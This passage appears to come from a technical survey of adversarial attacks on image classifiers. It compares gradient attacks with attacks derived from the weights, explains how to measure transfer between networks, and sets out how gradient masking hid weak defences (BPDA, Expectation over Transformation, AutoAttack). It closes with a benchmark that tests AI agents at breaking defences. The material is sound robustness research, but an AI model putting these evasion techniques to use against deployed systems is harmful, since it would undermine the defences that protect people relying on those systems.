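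A version with biases and a ReLU on the logits gave 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. This result adds little, because the ReLU doesn't change the gradient of the margin between two classes whose logits are both positive.

Attacks that never compute a gradient are a slightly better test. On the 90-class network, at a budget of 0.1, the direction PGD found had a cosine of 0.97 with the formula's direction. The cosine was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small random changes, and 0.55 for Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores. All three are far above chance, but any effective attack should move towards the formula's direction because it is the best one for this network.

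### Where the two attacks disagree

A ReLU at the output can make the two attacks give different results. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress features with a matrix W and then reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each row of WᵀW shows how strongly every input affects one output. Without superposition, a row is 1 for its own feature and 0 elsewhere. Superposition replaces those zeros with small positive and negative numbers. An attacker can scale a row to the perturbation budget and add it to the input.

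The researchers first tried gradient descent. In the networks trained on the sparsest data, the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed back no gradient, so the attacks worked poorly. This is gradient masking, though nobody had tried to defend the network. The researchers then used the most damaging row of WᵀW as the attack instead, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

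In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used both kinds of attack on similar networks, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They point out that each row gives the best attack on one output, but the network's loss is the squared error over all 100 outputs, so a row can be a poor choice for raising the loss. Their main attack instead adds a little noise to move the ReLUs away from zero, then takes one gradient step.

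Vulnerability to the attack computed from the rows of WᵀW rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99. Vulnerability to the gradient attack also rose overall, but dropped sharply for networks that store features in opposite pairs along the same line. A tester who ran only one of these attacks could have drawn a different conclusion about those networks. Neither paper reports the angle between the two perturbations.

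### Trained image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also looked for the effects of interference in vision transformers, image classifiers with many non-linear layers. They trained these on CIFAR-10 with an extra layer before the final one that compressed the representation to between 2 and 10 dimensions. The best pixel perturbation for such a network has no closed form, so they instead tested whether the final weights predict how an attack affects classes not involved in it.

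When an attack changes the classification from class s to class t, the predicted effect on the logit of every other class c is w_c · (w_t − w_s), which is computed from the weights alone. The measured effect is ∇ₓz_c · δ, the first-order change in the logit of c caused by the perturbation δ. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The researchers correlated the predicted and measured effects across classes, excluding s and t because they would have inflated the result. At a budget of 2/255, the average correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions, 0.81 with 3, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10.

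Poor classification is unlikely to explain the high correlation with 2 dimensions, even though the transformer's clean accuracy was only 58.7% with 2 dimensions, compared with 89.3% with 10. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had a clean accuracy of 94.5% with 2 dimensions and 97.2% with 10, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the transformer's correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

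A high correlation doesn't require an explicit bottleneck. In transformers without one, raising the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the representation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These results are stronger evidence than the synthetic ones, because many non-linear layers separate the pixels from the final weights and the attack could have moved the representation in some other direction. But the researchers report no random-direction baseline here, and for small bottlenecks it would not be close to zero. A successful attack must raise t relative to s, so it must move the representation in a direction roughly within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s. In 2 dimensions, if the class vectors were evenly spaced around a circle and the movement were otherwise random, the average correlation over all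 classes would be about 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.5 in 3 dimensions. The measured values of 0.89 and 0.81 are clearly higher, but some of the agreement, and some of its decline in wider bottlenecks, probably comes from the number of dimensions alone.

The final layer's weights also predict only what happens to the logits. To find which pixels to change, an attacker has to backpropagate w_t − w_s through all the earlier layers at the image being attacked, which gives the gradient.

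For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, the first layer's weights can give some information about the pixels. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained two such networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with a penalty that concentrates the first layer's effect in a few directions. They then measured the cosine between attacks on 100 images and each of the top 20 singular vectors of the first weight matrix, which are the input directions that the layer stretches most.

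The attacks spread over all 20 directions in the ordinary network but concentrated on a few in the penalised one. On one image, PGD settled on the top singular vector within six steps. NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs for random changes, reached the vulnerable directions after about 200 steps. Barsbey and colleagues give these cosines only as plots, without a random baseline, and a singular vector of the first layer doesn't indicate which class the change will favour. The contrast between the networks nevertheless fits the rule for quadratic scores. A direction computed from the weights is a good guide to gradient attacks when a few directions dominate, but not when many matter about equally.

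### What each attack is good for

A gradient attack with several random starts is better for measuring robust accuracy, because it adapts to each image. In the two-input example, it needed a smaller change than the mask did at the first two points, and it didn't require the sign to be specified.

A weight-derived attack, such as a fitted filter, can serve as a check on the gradient attack. If a mask fools the network on an image where PGD failed within the same budget, PGD missed an adversarial example. A tester can also start PGD from the image plus the mask and from the image minus the mask, which takes only two extra runs. Weight-derived directions also help explain an attack by showing which classes and patterns a perturbation exploits, and they suit an attacker who must choose one perturbation before seeing any images.

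Success rates from different papers don't show which kind of attack is stronger. The singular-vector attack had a fooling rate of about 60% on ImageNet, and the kernel attack reduced robust accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments used different images, networks, budgets and measures of success.

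## Measuring whether an attack transfers to another network

An attacker who can't get a network's weights can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope it also works on the original network. If it does, the attack transfers. The network used to compute the perturbation is the source (or surrogate), and the network under attack is the target (or victim). A targeted attack also has a target class, called the chosen class below to avoid confusion.

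### How to run the test

The sources should be networks that the attacker could plausibly have. The targets should include some that differ from the sources in architecture and, if possible, in training data. Transfer is easy between two copies of one design trained from different random weights, so success there is weak evidence that an attack will transfer to an unknown network. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) and *TESSER* (2025) build attacks on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Both papers report results separately for other transformers and for convolutional networks, so a reader can see how much the attack depends on the similarity between source and target.

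The test set should contain only images that every source and target classifies correctly. Suppose a target has a clean accuracy of 75%, and an attack breaks 10% of the images it had right. If the tester counts every wrong answer as a success and the original mistakes stay wrong, the measured success rate is 32.5%. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* checks that both sources and targets get almost all of its test images right. *TESSER* requires this only of the sources, so some of its successes may be ordinary mistakes by the targets.

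This problem probably affects a large benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Their formula counts every adversarial example that the target misclassifies. 17 of their gradient-based attacks, weak and strong, have success rates between 39.7% and 49.7% on an adversarially trained network. The same attacks range from 7.5% to 46.3% on an ordinary transformer. The most likely explanation is that the adversarially trained network already misclassified well over a third of the images before the attacks.

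Fooling rates have a related problem, because they also count images that change from one wrong label to another. When Kuvshinova and colleagues attacked EfficientNetB3 with a sparse perturbation computed for that network, the fooling rate was 15.2%, but the attack caused errors on only 9.7% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

The tester must use the same norm, budget and number of steps for every pair of networks. The attacker must choose any other settings, such as which hidden layer to disturb, without looking at results on the target. If the networks take images of different sizes, the tester has to resize, crop or pad the perturbation, which can weaken it.

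The tester should report the results in a table with one row per source network and one column per target network, including each network's result against itself. The tester should also state which images the transfer rate is calculated over. If an attack fools the source on 50% of images and the target on 30%, and every image that fools the target also fools the source, the transfer rate is 30% over all images but 60% over the images that fooled the source.

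The table should also include a row for random noise of the same size as the attack. For an L-infinity attack, this means randomly adding or subtracting the full budget at each pixel value. For an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, it means changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels by that amount. Only success above the random-noise rate is evidence that the source network's weights helped.

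A targeted attack succeeds only when the network outputs the class the attacker chose. With a thousand classes, a wrong label picked at random would match that class about 0.1% of the time, so an attack can change most predictions and still almost never produce the chosen one. The attacker must also choose the class before seeing the results. One of Warnecke and Rieck's fitted filters often produced the label "window screen", and anyone who picked that label afterwards could have reported an untargeted attack as a targeted one.

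### Gradient attacks

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in 2013, in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different images. In 2016 and 2017, Papernot and others used substitute models they had trained themselves to attack models whose weights they did not have.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares many newer methods under the same conditions. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. The table below gives untargeted success rates, in per cent, for five attacks computed on ResNet-50. The first four targets are convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and the last four are transformers.

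| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 70.8 | 84.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 83.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 81.9 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 | 47.0 | 61.9 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 | 54.5 | 72.9 |
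| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start. It takes ten small steps and almost always fools ResNet-50, but it transfers worse than single-step FGSM to every other network in the table. A common explanation is that taking many steps fits the perturbation to peculiarities of the source network. Part of the difference may also be that I-FGSM produces a smaller perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM takes steps of 1.6/255, so a value reaches that limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If the sign is positive seven times and negative three times, the value ends up 6.4/255 from where it started.

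MI-FGSM adds momentum. It keeps a running total of past gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

and steps along the signs of the total, where μ sets how much of the past to keep. Directions that persist from step to step build up, while directions that keep reversing cancel out. VMI-FGSM also averages the gradient over points around the current image, which removes some of the variation that is specific to one point. Both changes help a great deal, although momentum also tends to make the perturbation larger by keeping the signs steady.

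Success against the source is therefore a poor guide to transfer. Four of the five attacks fool ResNet-50 at least 97% of the time, but their success against ViT ranges from 7.5% to 46.3%. The choice of target affects the measured transfer rate about as much as the choice of attack. MI-FGSM fools VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than half the time, but ViT only 14.5% of the time. Each of these attacks also fooled Swin more often than ViT, although both are transformers.

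Wang and colleagues also found that some published methods fail to beat established ones, and they blame unfair comparisons. One attack, AI-FGTM, replaces plain momentum with a more elaborate rule for adapting the steps. Its average success rate across all the networks and defences in the benchmark was 36.3%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

Targeted attacks transfer much less often. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested them on three transformers, with randomly chosen target classes. The existing Logit attack produced the target class between 0.6% and 2.8% of the time on average, depending on the setting. The paper's own method, which attacks the image block by block as well as globally, raised this to between 1.0% and 7.7%. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 66.7% and 175%, but even the better attack failed more than 90% of the time on average. These rates are not directly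 comparable with the untargeted ones above, because the attacks differ, but the gap is large enough that a claim that an attack "transfers to transformers" does not imply that an attacker can choose the output.

### Perturbations from a hidden layer

A universal perturbation that disturbs a hidden layer is fixed before the attacker sees the test images, so it might be expected to depend less on details of the source. Khrulkov and Oseledets took the best singular-vector perturbation for each of three networks and tried it on the other two, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 10/255. These are the fooling rates:

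| Source | On VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did (60% against 52% for VGG-16, and 47% against 44% for ResNet50). This can happen because the method maximises the disturbance to one layer, not the number of errors, so a network's own perturbation need not be the most harmful one for it. The attacks on VGG-16 and ResNet50 were therefore weaker than they could have been.

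Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these perturbations transfer because networks of many designs learn to detect edges, and the perturbations are full of edge-like patterns. This explanation is plausible, but they report no fooling rate for random noise or for an ordinary edge pattern of the same strength. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have very similar designs, so the results on ResNet50 are better evidence of transfer between designs.

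Kuvshinova and colleagues repeated the test on nine networks, including two transformers, with both dense and sparse perturbations. The table below shows the fooling rates of the sparse attack for four of the networks. Italics mark the rates for each network's own perturbation.

| Source | On InceptionV3 | On ResNet152 | On EfficientNetB3 | On ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | *85.0%* | 95.9% | 14.7% | 58.3% |
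| ResNet152 | 60.4% | *94.8%* | 10.2% | 29.6% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 41.0% | 66.0% | *15.2%* | 29.8% |
| ViT | 63.7% | 97.2% | 10.2% | *52.5%* |

Perturbations computed from one network again fooled some other networks more often than those networks' own perturbations did. The perturbation from InceptionV3 did so on five of the other eight networks. Transfer also depended on direction. The perturbation from ViT fooled ResNet152 97.2% of the time, but the one from ResNet152 fooled ViT only 29.6% of the time.

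Whether an attack transfers seems to depend more on the target network than on the source. Among the nine networks, every perturbation made for a different network fooled the three ResNets at least 66% of the time, and none fooled EfficientNetB3 more than 15% of the time. The perturbation made for EfficientNetB3 barely worked on that network but fooled ResNet101 77% of the time. One possible reason is that ResNets are easily fooled by any scattering of extreme pixels. The paper doesn't test randomly placed pixels of the same strength, so the high rates don't show how much of the damage depends on the source's weights.

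The dense perturbations, with a budget of 10/255, usually transferred less well, with most fooling rates between 8% and 35%. In two exceptions, perturbations from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 fooled InceptionV3 90% and 88% of the time. InceptionV3's own dense perturbation fooled it only 28% of the time, and none of the other six from other networks exceeded 25%. Kuvshinova and colleagues don't discuss these two results, and someone should reproduce them before relying on them. The researchers also had to crop perturbations or pad them with zeros when the networks' input sizes differed, so some of the other rates may understate how well the attack transfers.

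### From a kernel to a trained network

The neural tangent kernel attack always involves transfer, because the attacker computes it from a formula for an infinitely wide network and uses it on a real one. In Tsilivis and Kempe's tests, it worked about as well as FGSM attacks computed from the trained networks themselves.

The conditions were very favourable, because the networks were wide and had a small learning rate, and the kernel matched their architecture and training images exactly. To compare the two during training, the researchers matched the kernel's training time to the network's by hand at one point and assumed that the times stayed proportional after that. They also subtracted each network's untrained output from its later output, because the formula ignores the random starting weights, but a real attacker would have to deal with the whole output.

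Separately trained networks had nearly the same gradients as the kernel, and therefore as one another. This explains why attacks transfer between networks of the same design in this narrow setting. Tsilivis and Kempe point out that the kernel of a deeper fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel of a shallower one, which could give networks of different depths similar weaknesses. They did not test whether attacks transfer between depths, and they say the claim that kernel attacks match white-box attacks needs deeper study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

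### Masks from bilinear layers

There is indirect evidence that masks computed from the weights of bilinear networks would transfer. Pearce and colleagues trained five MNIST networks of each size and compared their eigenvectors. The top eigenvectors for each digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across runs, generally higher for larger networks. Networks of similar but unequal sizes also had mostly similar top eigenvectors.

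This is far above chance, but it doesn't measure transfer. Pearce and colleagues never try a mask from one network on another, in the main text or the appendices. The later papers by Dooms and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues don't contain a direct test either.

Similar eigenvectors don't guarantee that a mask will transfer, because the pseudoinverse can magnify small differences. Take the earlier example with eigenvectors v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), where the mask for v₁ is m₁ = (1, −0.75). Suppose a second network's version of v₁ has a cosine of 0.85 with the original. If it leans towards v₂, it is (0.85, 0.53), and its dot product with the mask is only 0.45, compared with 1 in the source network. If it leans the other way, the dot product is 1.25. Adding v₁ instead of the mask would give 0.85 in either case. The eigenvector is therefore more predictable than the mask when the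 attacker doesn't know the target's weights, but it is also more likely to produce a visible digit.

A direct test would take little compute. A researcher could train five networks from different random weights, compute masks from each, and measure every network's accuracy under each set of masks, with shuffled masks and plain eigenvectors as baselines. Training some of the networks on separate halves of the data would also test the overfitting explanation. If the border masks exploit a few odd training images, as that explanation implies, they should transfer between networks trained on those images and fail on the others.

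### Two explanations for transfer

Ilyas and others proposed that adversarial examples exploit predictive but fragile patterns in the data, which could also explain transfer. Training rewards every network for using such a pattern, and if two networks have both learned it, an attack that reverses it fools both.

In their best-known experiment, which Tsilivis and Kempe summarise, the researchers train a network on images that look mislabelled to a person. They take a picture of a dog, perturb it until a trained network classifies it as a cat, and label the result "cat". They treat the rest of the training set the same way. A new network trained only on these images nevertheless classifies unmodified test images better than chance. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that are associated with the class "cat" and that a second network can learn. In a companion experiment, the researchers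 tried to remove the fragile patterns from the images before training. Ordinary training on the cleaned images then produced a network with some robust accuracy.

Tsilivis and Kempe add some support from kernels. They split each kernel's prediction into features and found that these were fairly consistent across seven fully connected and convolutional architectures. But they compared only the top five features side by side, and those tend to survive small perturbations. They also show that different architectures have similar numbers of fragile features, which is weaker evidence that the fragile features are the same patterns.

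Stevinson and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how networks arrange features in superposition. An attack exploits the overlaps between feature directions, so it should work on another network only if the overlaps there are similar. Rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference. If a second network has QW_e and Qw_c in place of W_e and w_c, where Q is a rotation, its best perturbation is

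(QW_e)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which is the same as for the first network.

Changing the overlaps can weaken an attack or cancel its effect. In the earlier three-class example, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2, and the best change for raising class 1 over class 2 was proportional to (1, −1, 1.41). That change raises the margin by 4 units. In a network with v₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the same change raises it by only 2. With v₃ = (−1, 1)/√2, the effects of the three inputs cancel exactly, so the margin does not change.

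Stevinson and colleagues expected networks to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere as little as possible, so stronger correlations should leave fewer good arrangements. To test this, they varied the correlations in their synthetic data and trained ten networks from different random weights on each version, giving 45 pairs per version. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied widely between networks, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When inputs were coupled in pairs, so that both were active together, the rate was 33%. In the third version, the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes tended to be active together, so every network learned nearly the same arrangement and the rate rose to 98%.

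This is a large effect in the predicted direction, but the researchers changed the arrangement by changing the data, so other consequences of the correlations could have contributed. Comparing pairs of networks within the independent version, where some arrangements should match by chance, would separate the effect of the arrangement from those other consequences. The transfer rates also come from small networks with two internal dimensions. In larger networks, with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the ring-shaped correlations still produced similar arrangements (a correlation of 0.80 between networks), but the paper gives no transfer rates for them.

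For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues measured how the class vectors were arranged but did not test whether attacks transferred between networks. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, the pattern of overlaps between class vectors had a correlation of between 0.80 and 0.99 across runs.

The two explanations disagree about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and others treat fragility as a property of the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that doesn't. In their synthetic task, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when the network had as many dimensions as classes. This supports their explanation, since it shows that the compressed networks were vulnerable because of the compression and not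 because of fragile patterns in the data.

Otherwise the explanations are compatible, and Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a complement to existing ones. Superposition could also produce the result with mislabelled images. The perturbation (1, −1, 1.41) includes some real evidence for class 1, so a new network trained on such inputs, all labelled "class 1", could learn that the first input indicates that class. In both explanations, the data makes separately trained networks alike, either by supplying the same patterns or by favouring the same arrangement.

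Attacks might transfer because networks arrange their class vectors similarly or because they learn the same patterns from the data. These explanations could lead to different predictions for networks that learn from the same data but arrange their class vectors differently. Stevinson and colleagues found such networks when they fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of photographs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and its class vectors were about evenly spaced, but their order differed between runs. Attacks should transfer less well between these runs than between transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 if the arrangement controls transfer, whereas the order should make little difference if shared patterns matter more. The fine-tuned networks also start from the same weights, which could help attacks transfer for an unrelated reason, so a good test would fine-tune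 several separately pretrained transformers.

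## Testing a defence against the scores set by adversarial training

Transferred attacks can expose a faulty test of a defence. In 2018, the developers of thermometer encoding, a defence for CIFAR-10, attacked it using gradients and measured a robust accuracy of 80% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Adversarial examples transferred from a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who has the weights can run any attack that an attacker without them can, so the gradient attack should have lowered the accuracy at least as much as the transferred one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attributes the difference to gradient masking and reports a new attack that lowered the accuracy to 30%.

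### Three kinds of masking

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which the design of a defence can leave an attacker without useful gradients.

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each of several thresholds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels has the same effect. Gradients can also exist but be wrong, for instance because of numerical instability.

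Random gradients (Athalye and colleagues call them stochastic) occur when a defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image, such as resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random hidden units. A backward pass gives the gradient for one set of choices, but the network will use a different set when it classifies the finished adversarial example.

Vanishing gradients shrink towards zero during backpropagation through a long computation. Gradients can also explode, which is just as unhelpful. Some defences "purify" an image by running an optimisation loop on it before classifying it, and backpropagating through every pass of the loop is like backpropagating through a very deep network. An ordinary network can have the same problem if its logits are so large that the softmax saturates, as in the rescaling example from Croce and Hein.

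### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack should be stronger, so it is probably stuck.
- An attack that uses no gradients from the defended network succeeds more often than one that does.
- Some images survive however large the budget is. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.
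- Raising the budget does not raise the success rate.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

Carlini and colleagues turn these signs into routine tests. They recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget until accuracy reaches zero, and trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can do better on average and still fail on images where a gradient-free attack succeeds.

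One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested shows the second sign. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The best gradient attack lowered this to 32.3%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20.4%.

A defence can show these signs and still be robust, because they show only that an attack is missing adversarial examples. On MNIST, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than every gradient attack on eight of the nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. One of those eight has a certificate that guarantees at least 93.3% accuracy, and it kept 94.9% under the best gradient attack and 94.0% under Square Attack. The gradient attacks were therefore slightly too weak, but the network was robust at the budget tested.

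A defence can show none of these signs and still not be robust. Carlini and colleagues note that randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks as well as gradient-based ones.

### Recovering a useful gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Many defences compute f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image and changes it only slightly. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

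∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Suppose a defence rounds a single pixel x to the nearest multiple of 0.2, giving v, and computes the score v − 0.5, where a positive score is correct. At x = 0.6 the score is 0.1. The true derivative is zero, because a tiny change to x does not change the rounded value. The stand-in gives a derivative of 1, so the attacker lowers the pixel to reduce the score. With a budget of 0.12, the attacker can lower the pixel to 0.48, which rounds to 0.4, and the score becomes −0.1.

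The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely or was many times weaker. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

For thermometer encoding, the stand-in replaces each abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the threshold. The encoding alone had seemed to give 50% robust accuracy, but the BPDA attack lowered this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the attack lowered robust accuracy from 80% to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network had trained against a weaker attack and could not adapt to the stronger one.

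For random gradients, the remedy is to average. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average output by averaging the gradients from several runs. This method is called Expectation over Transformation. Suppose the noise in one entry of the gradient follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times the entry's true value. A single run gives the right sign about 63% of the time, while an average over 20 runs gives it about 93% of the time.

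One defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs. Its developers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and lowered the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to fix the random choices at one value first. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, probably a fault in the attack. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back.

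The attacker can search only among images that a purifying loop g leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), and follows the gradient with respect to z. Because g returns h(z) unchanged, the attacker does not have to differentiate through the loop.

This last method has a practical weakness, seen in Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each MNIST image with the closest image a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real version searches imperfectly and altered them. A BPDA attack on the real version succeeded only 45% of the time.

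When an attack fails because of its loss function, changing the loss can be enough to make it succeed. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD left the network with 89.5% accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 0% when it used a targeted version of their difference-of-logits ratio.

### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none had a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model. The table gives the accuracy that remains under attack when each defence is used alone.

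| Defence | What it does | Main attack method | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into ones and zeros | Stand-in | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Stand-in and averaging | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances between inputs | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random hidden units | Averaging | 0% |
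| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Stand-in | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | Stand-in | 55% |

The detector in the third row failed against an attack that didn't take the detector into account. The attacker computed the adversarial examples from the original classifier alone, choosing ones that it misclassified with higher confidence than usual.

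The other two of the nine defences used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for them. Researchers kept finding faulty evaluations of other defences. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to a benchmark paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and others.

### AutoAttack as a minimum

Many of these failures came from weak or badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune anything. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

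1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted difference-of-logits ratio, run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet, so the second and third attacks could miss an easier target there.

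Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those.

Using several attacks protects against the failure of any one of them. The cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four on the same network, Square Attack up to 70 points worse and FAB up to 59. The targeted ratio attack was never more than 12 points worse. The attacks also break different images. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 33.6% under the targeted ratio attack, 31.2% under FAB, and 29.4% when an image counted as correct only if all four attacks failed on it.

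Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but say that it is not the ultimate attack. Its settings suit the kinds of network they had in mind, and a new defence may make it fail by accident. For this reason, the RobustBench ranking restricts which defences it accepts. According to Croce and colleagues, an eligible defence must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, make no random choices when classifying, and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude most of the designs that defeated gradient attacks in 2018. If a defence breaks one of the rules, a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence of its robustness.

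Developers may also tune their defences to survive AutoAttack in particular. RobustBench therefore invites attacks designed for individual defences and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each one.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. It is harder to standardise than AutoAttack because the right attack depends on the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest first working out why existing attacks might fail, then changing the attack to remove that obstacle. For example, if the defence includes a detector, the attacker should use a loss that covers both evading the detector and causing an error.

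Several of their checks test the attack. The tester can remove the parts of the defence meant to provide robustness and attack the remaining network. If it still appears robust, something else is blocking the attack. A new attack should also work on a defence known to be broken. Doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate; if it does, the original attack stopped too early.

A developer who claims that a defence is robust has to argue that no attack within the threat model would succeed, so one successful attack is enough to refute the claim. An evaluation that lists many failed attacks may still be weak if the attacks are nearly the same, as I-FGSM and PGD are.

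### A closed-form attack as a check

Carlini and colleagues recommend transferred attacks against defences that mask gradients, because the attacker computes these attacks on another network without following the defended network's gradients. The same reasoning applies to an attack computed from the weights by algebra, which doesn't follow those gradients either.

Multiplying all the logits of a bilinear network by 1,000 can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, causing PGD to fail on some images. The scaling also changes the interaction matrix Q to 1,000Q, which has the same eigenvectors, so a mask built from them doesn't change and can still fool the network on those images.

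Other attacks from the earlier sections avoid only some kinds of masking. The singular-vector attack differentiates a hidden layer instead of the loss, so a saturated softmax does not affect it, but a rounding step before that layer would. Fitting an image filter by gradient descent requires gradients of the loss, so it can fail for the same reasons as PGD. The neural tangent kernel attack does not use the trained network, but it works well only on networks that the kernel describes.

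The best evidence for this kind of check comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where inactive ReLUs blocked most gradients but an attack computed directly from the weights still worked. Masks for image classifiers have been tested much less. They are also usually weaker than a working gradient attack, so a mask's failure is almost no evidence that a defence works. It makes sense to add the mask to the other attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

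### Using AI agents to attack defences

An expert designing an adaptive attack spends much of the time getting someone else's code to run. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long reimplementing the 2018 defences as evaluating them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with code that implements it, and has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence.

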